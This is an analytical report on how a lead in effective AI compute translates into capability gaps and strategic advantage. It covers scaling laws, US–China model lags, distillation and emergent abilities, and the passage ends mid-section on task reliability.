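# How a lead in effective compute translates into strategic advantage

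## What is an effective-compute lead, and what makes an advantage decisive?

Developers build modern AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they call this computing power "compute". Compute is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model), and the one that governments can most easily count and withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps. Governments have therefore subsidised chip production at home and restricted chip sales to rivals.

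Those policies make sense only if having more compute than a rival gives a country some advantage over it. Some strategists go much further and believe that a large enough lead in AI would let one state or company dominate all the others. Counting chips isn't enough to establish either belief, because a lead in compute has to produce better AI, and better AI has to produce something a rival cannot match or withstand. The lead can shrink or grow at each step.

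### Compute and effective compute

In the strict sense, compute is a number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) convert between the two for one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten such chips would do the same work in about 17 hours, so a rival with a tenth of the chips can still complete the calculation in ten times the time.

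The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to how well a model performs, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. A training method's algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. In image classification, the compute needed to reach a given level halved every nine months, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

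Effective compute puts the two together. It is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to some fixed reference method:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations and $A$ is how many times more efficient the training method is than the reference method. Suppose one lab has twice as many chips as another, runs them for just as long, and trains with a method that is three times as efficient. Its effective-compute lead is 2 × 3, or 6 to 1. The lead in efficiency is less secure than the lead in chips, because an employee could take the training method to the competitor, which would reduce the overall lead to 2 to 1.

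The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which combined better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms to estimate that the effective training compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Any such figure depends on the chosen measure of performance, which might be test loss (a model's average prediction error on data it did not train on) or the score on a benchmark (a standardised test for AI systems). Estimates of effective compute are therefore uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts its doubling time from better algorithms at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on the scale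 of compute and on the method it is compared with.

### Compute for what?

"A tenfold compute lead" is an incomplete phrase until one knows what the operations are for.

Training compute is the total used to make one model. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, although they cite estimates that later refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Researchers use experiment compute for trial runs to find out which methods work. It isn't counted in the finished model's training total, but it produces much of the next model's algorithmic efficiency. Inference compute is used to run a model after training, and the amount developers have limits how many copies they can run at once.

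A nation's total stock of compute is a capacity, meaning the operations per second that all the chips in the country could perform, however their owners use them. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, treated capacity separately from the compute used to train a model. It set one reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and another for computing clusters above a certain speed.

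These leads can differ widely. A country might have ten times its rival's chips but split them evenly among five competing companies, while the rival pools all of its chips in a single project. The country then leads 10 to 1 in national stock, but only 2 to 1 in the largest training run each side can attempt. If each company uses half its chips to serve customers, the lead in training runs disappears.

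The usual totals also miss some of the compute behind a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can gain more capability per operation than from ordinary training. But training the teacher also took compute, so a follower that seems to use little compute may owe part of its result to the leader's larger training runs.

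### From compute to advantage

Several steps lie between chips and an advantage over a rival. Compute increases a system's general capability, meaning how well it does across many kinds of problem. Greater general capability makes the system more likely to succeed at a particular task. Somebody then has to use that success in the world in a way that leaves the rival worse off by comparison.

In software security, for example, a state might train a model with more compute than its adversary has, and the model might be better overall. It may still not be good enough to find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system. If it does find one, an agency with the staff and legal authority must act on the finding, by repairing the state's own networks or breaking into someone else's. If the adversary's weaker model has already found the same flaw and the adversary's engineers have fixed it,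 the break-in fails and the extra compute gives the state no advantage in this case.

Something can go wrong at each step from compute to military power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cautions that training on large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem, so a country may own the chips and still lack a powerful model. Heim and Koessler note that test loss improves smoothly with compute while benchmark scores can jump, which makes it hard to predict from compute alone when a model will be able to do a given task. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might let one actor dominate the world, describes obstacles to turning intelligence into military power: a new weapon may need energy and slow physical experiments, the armed forces have to integrate it with their existing equipment, and it may not work in the field.

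### Proportional, diminishing and threshold relations

How much of a lead survives a given step depends on how that step's output responds to its input. Three simple relationships between input and output cover most cases. Let $C$ be effective compute and $V$ be whatever it produces.

In a proportional relation, $V = C$ (up to a constant), so ten times the input gives ten times the output. Running copies of a finished model is close to this, because a company with ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many copies.

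In a diminishing relation, each further unit of input adds less than the one before. For example, if $V = \log_{10} C$, every tenfold increase in compute $C$ adds one point to $V$, so widening a lead from one point to two requires increasing the compute ratio from 10:1 to 100:1. General capability seems to have diminishing returns to compute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) describes scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns.

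In a threshold relation, the output $V$ is 0 when the input $C$ is below some level $T$ and 1 when $C \geq T$, so input beyond $T$ adds nothing. For example, a model that can complete only nine-tenths of a working exploit can't use it to break into a system.

The table applies each function to the same 10-to-1 lead in three positions, with compute in units of the threshold, so $T = 1$. Each entry is the leader's output minus the follower's.

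| Follower's and leader's compute | Proportional | Diminishing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 | 0 |

Under the threshold relation, the lead matters only in the middle row, where the leader is past the threshold and can do the task but the rival cannot. In the other two rows, either neither can do it or both can. The ratio between them is the same in all three rows, so the value of a tenfold lead can't be determined without knowing where both sides stand relative to the threshold.

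The shapes also combine. Suppose capability grows with the logarithm of compute, gaining one point for each tenfold increase, and each task requires a certain level of capability. A tenfold lead then puts the leader one point ahead, and the only tasks it can do that the follower can't are those whose requirements fall within that gap. If the follower's effective compute keeps growing, the follower will be able to do those tasks too, and its growth rate determines how many months the leader is the only one able to do them. After that, the leader may still have an advantage in volume. Once both sides can find software flaws, the one with ten times the inference compute can search ten times as much code.

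### When is an advantage decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, summarises the related argument that a single AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

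The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the world the holder lives in, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses an even stricter definition, which requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents.

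Most leads, including very valuable ones, fall far short of Bostrom's definition. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, applies the Elo scale from chess to war. On that scale, a player 400 points stronger than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, which was enough to be decisive in that war. He also guesses that the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which works out at roughly a 15% chance of winning. Though the numbers are only guesses, they illustrate how an advantage can settle one war, or one market, without meeting Bostrom's definition, because the holder has to prevail over everybody who might combine against it. A lead also may not last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adapts Bostrom's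 term to economies and uses it only for leads that compound.

Definitions differ on whether a decisive advantage requires the will to use it. Bostrom and Kokotajlo both separate the ability to dominate from the decision to do so. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires both the ability and a plausible political will to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology. Its historical comparison is the early Cold War, when by its account only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The American position therefore fails the essay's test for lack of will, whether or not the United States was able to dominate the world. Bostrom's definition is more useful for judging what compute is worth, because the amount of compute a government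 has doesn't determine what it is willing to do with it.

Kokotajlo argues that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. He reasons that if AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough to do the same. He calls this an argument by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for the present day, the case that matters most. The world of thirty years ago already had nuclear missiles on submarines, and it is far from obvious that any state today could dominate that world without suffering devastating retaliation. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough, and that even superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would not obviously confer a decisive advantage.

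Expert opinion divides along similar lines. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents cheaply, and a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over the rest. (Adherents of the remaining doctrine expect humanity to lose control of such systems altogether.)

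A decisive strategic advantage, as defined above, is a threshold, and nobody knows where it lies. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the level of intelligence needed for such an advantage as an open research question. Effective compute can be quantified, but it is an input, and several uncertain steps separate it from world domination.

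## How much general capability does a tenfold compute lead buy?

A laboratory with ten times its rival's effective compute can train a model that the rival can probably match five to ten months later, if both laboratories' compute keeps growing at the same pace. This estimate is based on research into how benchmark scores rise with training compute, and the record of American and Chinese models since 2023 is a rough test of it.

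### Prediction error falls slowly

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that test loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The curve is a power law: multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. A common way to write it is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_{\infty}$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the reducible loss, where $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast this loss falls as compute increases.

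"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) used a formula without an irreducible loss term and estimated the exponent for compute at about 0.05. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss would take $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, times the compute.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used, and that a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same compute. Their formula first subtracts an irreducible loss and implies a steeper exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, returns still diminish, but a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%.

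Neither percentage reveals how long a rival will need to build an equally good model. For that one needs a scale of capability.

### Putting models on one scale

Individual benchmarks make poor scales because each covers only a narrow band of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, one can estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

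The link between the two is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(s_b\,(a_m - d_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The capability of model $m$ is $a_m$, the difficulty of benchmark $b$ is $d_b$, and the slope $s_b$ depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 5 and two models lie 0.39 units apart. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores about 87%. On a benchmark one unit easier with the same slope, both score above 99%, although the capability gap is the same.

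The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On that scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65.

The estimation of capabilities uses no information about compute, which makes the next step informative. Within a family of models built by the same recipe, the researchers expected capability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

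$$a = k \ln C + b$$

The constant $k$ measures how much capability extra compute adds, and $b$ measures the quality of the recipe. Three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The estimates of $k$ were 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168.

A tenfold compute lead therefore adds $0.168 \times \ln 10$, or 0.39 units. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about the distance from GPT-4o to o1-mini, a small early model trained to reason through problems at length before answering. The paper also relates capability to time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. By its fitted formula, a gain of 0.39 units multiplies the time horizon by about four, so if the follower's model can manage one-hour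 tasks, the leader's can manage tasks of about four hours.

These figures come from a weak sample of twelve models, all from one company. The newest family has the lowest $k$, and the researchers could not explain why. If 0.12 is closer to the true value for current models, a tenfold lead adds only 0.28 units.

The assumption that one number can describe a model is also false, as the researchers acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for about 81% of the variation. A laboratory with a general lead is likely to be ahead on most tests, though perhaps not on the one that matters to a particular customer or ministry.

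Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and combines its own tests with independent leaderboards and developers' reports to limit the effect of developers publishing only their best results. The scale is linear, so a gain of ten points should mean the same at 100 as at 140. Based on the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit in the original paper is about 24 ECI points, so a tenfold compute lead comes to roughly nine points.

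### From a ratio to months

Nine points, or 0.39 units, is still abstract. Strategists usually ask how long a lead lasts, and there are two ways to calculate it.

One starts from the growth of effective compute. Suppose the leader has $R$ times the follower's effective compute and both multiply theirs by $g$ each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once it has grown by a factor of $R$, which takes

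$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

If physical training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of $g = 15$ a year. A tenfold lead then lasts about 10 months and a sixteenfold lead about 12. The 60% larger lead lasts only two months longer because its duration depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio.

The other method uses the pace of the frontier, meaning the best models in existence at each date, instead of effective compute. It divides the capability the lead adds by the capability the frontier gains in a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gained 0.55 units a year over their whole period, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they allow the trend to change once, the best fit puts the change in April 2024, with gains of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A tenfold lead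 is worth 8.4 months at the whole-period pace and 6.7 months at the pace since April 2024.

The faster figure is uncertain. When the researchers tested their method for finding such breaks on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The break they found in the real data was a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. However, they note that it agrees with a separate finding that time horizons began to grow faster in 2024.

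The second method is the same calculation as the first, but with a different estimate of how fast effective compute is growing. Dividing $k \ln R$ by a yearly gain is the same as dividing $\ln R$ by $\text{gain}/k$, so $\text{gain}/k$ takes the place of $\ln g$.

| Basis for the estimate | Implied yearly growth of effective compute | Lag for a 10x lead | Lag for a 16x lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth of compute and efficiency | 15x | 10.2 months | 12.3 months |
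| Capability trend, whole period | 26x | 8.4 months | 10.2 months |
| Capability trend since April 2024 | 60x | 6.7 months | 8.1 months |

Most of the gap between 15x and 26x comes from algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year to better algorithms. By their formula, this means the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to physical compute growing about 4.5 times a year, close to the fivefold growth assumed above. So the main disagreement is whether efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year, and Ho and colleagues' own range for that rate runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

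Other estimates are just as unsettled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better training data. The headline estimate of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns a follower's cost of reaching a capability that somebody else has already reached. One participant in the discussion of it thinks 60 is too high but the conventional figure of 3 is too low.

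The jump from 26x to 60x comes instead from reasoning models, which account for every advance of the frontier in the paper's data after October 2024. These models gain capability from new kinds of training and from using more compute when they are run, and the Llama models used to estimate $k$ had neither advantage. The sixtyfold growth in "effective compute" therefore partly reflects gains from other sources. The second method is still better for judging how far behind a follower will be on the capability index, because it uses the pace at which the index has actually risen. Combining the lowest and highest values of $k$ with the two paces gives a range of about 5 to 10 months for a tenfold lead.

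All of these calculations assume that both sides grow equally fast. If they don't, there are two ways to measure how far behind the follower is, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes as backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, which is the lag that matters for strategy. If the leader has a tenfold lead and has been growing 15-fold a year, but the follower will grow only 8-fold a year, the backward-looking gap is 10 months and the forward-looking gap is 13. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because measuring the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

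### The United States and China

The United States and China are the obvious test case, because American laboratories have far more compute and both countries release models that outsiders can examine. Epoch AI compared the two countries' best models on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

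Epoch calculated the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4. By the end of the period, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

On the recent capability trend, a tenfold compute lead should correspond to seven months. Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest that the actual lead was about 16-fold. They put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure Epoch marks as speculative, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released three months later, at 4.2 × 10^24. By the formula above, a 16-fold lead should have produced a gap of 11 ECI points, but the actual gap was five.

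The formula fits another pair of models even worse. Epoch estimates, again speculatively, that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations, about 120 times the total for Kimi K2 Thinking. The formula predicts a gap of 19 points, but Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size, and such inefficiency can make a ratio of physical compute badly overstate the ratio of effective compute.

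By 2026 the estimates had spread out, partly because they measure different things:

- In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and saw the gap widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, the gap held fairly steady.
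- Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by four months and eight ECI points on average. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the national one.
- In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave a range of three to six months.
- Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

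A joint American and British assessment also placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 closer to six months behind on cyber tasks, as Chris McGuire notes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Epoch's two 2026 averages, eight points and four months, imply a pace of 24 points a year, well above the roughly 16 implied by the trend since April 2024. Much of the difference may come from the way laboratories release models. The top score rises in steps, and the lag in months starts when a new model passes the follower's score, however large the margin. For example, a follower two points above the old American model and eight below the new one is four months behind if the new one came out four months ago.

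By some measures the lead is very small. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers (The Next Web, 2026). The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the 39-point difference is more informative than the percentage. It means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, a real but modest edge in the quality of ordinary answers.

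The usual figures may also understate how far the follower is behind. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, ranking near the older GPT-5 instead of the newer models to which DeepSeek had compared it. In mathematics, though, it nearly matched the best American systems.

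### How much does copying explain?

China is less far behind the United States than its compute disadvantage alone would predict. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1. According to this account, that advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months on the ECI, but Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap by distilling stronger American models, leaving a lead of about six and a half months.

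Other sources give similar figures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if it could not follow the US closely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates, in the Hindustan Times article, that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk points to IFP's work on the question, so these don't count as three independent confirmations.

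The 13-month estimate depends heavily on how compute is converted to time. A sixteenfold lead equals 13 months only if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is close to the rate from the first method above. On the capability trend of Ho and colleagues, the same lead equals only 8 to 10 months. With an observed lag of six and a half months, distillation and everything else would then account for between one and a half and four months, instead of six and a half. "Half the gap" could be right, but it is at the high end of what the evidence supports.

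The label "distillation" may also cover too much. ChinaTalk prefers "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. A follower can adopt methods that the leader has shown to work, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, hire people who know what worked, or steal secrets. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds smuggled chips and remote access to hardware abroad, which narrow the compute gap itself. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

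### Can a compute-poor laboratory close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far such methods could take a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute. By its figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch's analysis, a method helps the follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because one that makes everyone's compute three times as productive leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

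The most ambitious route for a laboratory with less compute is to invent better methods than the leader. Having little compute may encourage this, because a risky idea that fails wastes less when training runs are small. But inventing new methods also takes compute. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and some innovations help more at larger scale, which favours laboratories that already have the compute to use them. Richer laboratories also hire researchers from poorer ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch points out that the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, and expects laboratories with little compute to innovate, if anything, more slowly than their rivals.

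Copying the leader's methods takes fewer resources than developing them. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards.

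A tenfold difference in compute should have left R1 about nine ECI points behind o1, which was already on the market. R1 scored 139, and converting o1's value in the Rosetta Stone paper gives roughly 141. This suggests that compute matters less for a short time after a breakthrough, when anyone who adopts the new technique can make large gains and nobody has yet scaled it up. The episode alarmed investors because it seemed to show that compute no longer mattered, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion.

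Epoch doubts that copying can generally close a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leader would have advanced further. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas, which is easier when the follower publishes its models.

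Epoch considers the third, distillation, the most promising. Its advantage has grown because American labs have shifted their training toward reinforcement learning. According to the Hindustan Times, they now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, so a developer spends compute on many failed attempts. A follower can train on the successful answers alone. In one published case, DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

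Epoch finds it hard to measure how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the compute savings were a few-fold on a set of hard science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Gains on a single test can mislead, so Epoch also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively guesses from this limited evidence that distillation narrows a compute gap "several times", though probably not ten times.

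This guess is closer to IFP's than it looks. Lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving the lag from a sixteenfold lead means reducing the lead to fourfold, the square root of 16. To do that, distillation would have to make the follower's compute four times as productive, which fits Epoch's "several".

Distillation has limits, however. Smaller students learn less from the teacher. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse on other tasks, particularly those that require recalling many facts. To reason well across many kinds of task, a follower probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower also cannot distil a model that the leader keeps private, and public measures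 of the gap don't include the leader's unreleased models.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that every AI laboratory, including American ones, uses distillation, and argues that it explains less of China's progress than those debating it in Washington assume.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since introduced countermeasures that it says cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99%, though it acknowledges that the effect may not last. If distillation accounts for half of China's catch-up, the lag should grow noticeably as Chinese firms release models trained without fresh American outputs. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach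 nine months. But tighter export controls are also in effect, so a longer lag would not by itself show whether the controls or the loss of distillation data was responsible.

### What would a longer lead require?

If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, a lead is hard to lose as well as hard to extend. A leader that gave up half its compute would lose only two to three months at the growth rates in the table above. ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to argue that the United States could slow its AI development somewhat without falling behind. It adds that if American laboratories held new models back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from.

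Doubling the length of a lead requires squaring the compute ratio. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of 15 to 1 and a 24-month lead requires 225 to 1. IFP estimates that the United States already has a ratio of about 15 to 1 in training compute. At the pace of capability growth since April 2024, these leads would require 60 to 1 and 3,600 to 1.

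## Why do some abilities appear suddenly as compute grows?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests, which smooths out jumps. On a single task, one model after another often fails before a slightly larger or newer one succeeds. If such jumps are real, a leader only a few index points ahead might have the only model that can do a particular job.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

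*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

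These jumps can surprise even the people who build the models. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested, using about eight times as much compute.

The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 training operations before it could do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do after a fifth as many, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the requirement. A developer therefore can't look up in advance how much compute an ability will require.

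In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only when every digit of the answer is right. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers by how far each was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

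Wei and colleagues had considered all-or-nothing scoring as an explanation the year before. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave the correct answers higher probability as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tests, which don't require the model to get a long string of digits right.

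In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found further evidence for real thresholds. They compared models by their prediction error in training instead of by size or compute. Models with the same error scored about the same, whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until the error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used scoring that gives partial credit.

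Researchers have not settled why some abilities appear suddenly as compute grows. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, devotes a section to whether emergent abilities exist. Forecasts of task performance are also still unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on how task performance changes with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

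Much of this dispute matters less than it seems for judging the value of a lead. Even if Schaeffer and his colleagues are right that the underlying skill grows smoothly, its usefulness can still jump, because an exploit that is nine-tenths finished, for example, is useless. Somebody who needs a task done therefore has to count complete successes. Forecasters should prefer scores with partial credit, because these can reveal progress before a model completes its first task.

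### Long tasks magnify small differences

A little arithmetic shows how smooth improvement produces a jump. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent of each other, and a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of completing the task is then

$$S = p^n$$

| Steps in the task | 95% reliable per step | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
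| 10 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.7% | 8% |

Systems with 95% and 99% reliability look much alike on a single step. Over 100 steps, the first almost never finishes, while the second finishes more than a third of the time.

One can also turn the formula round and ask how long a task a system can complete at a given success rate $s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the answer under the same assumptions:

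$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{\ln (1/s)}{\varepsilon}$$

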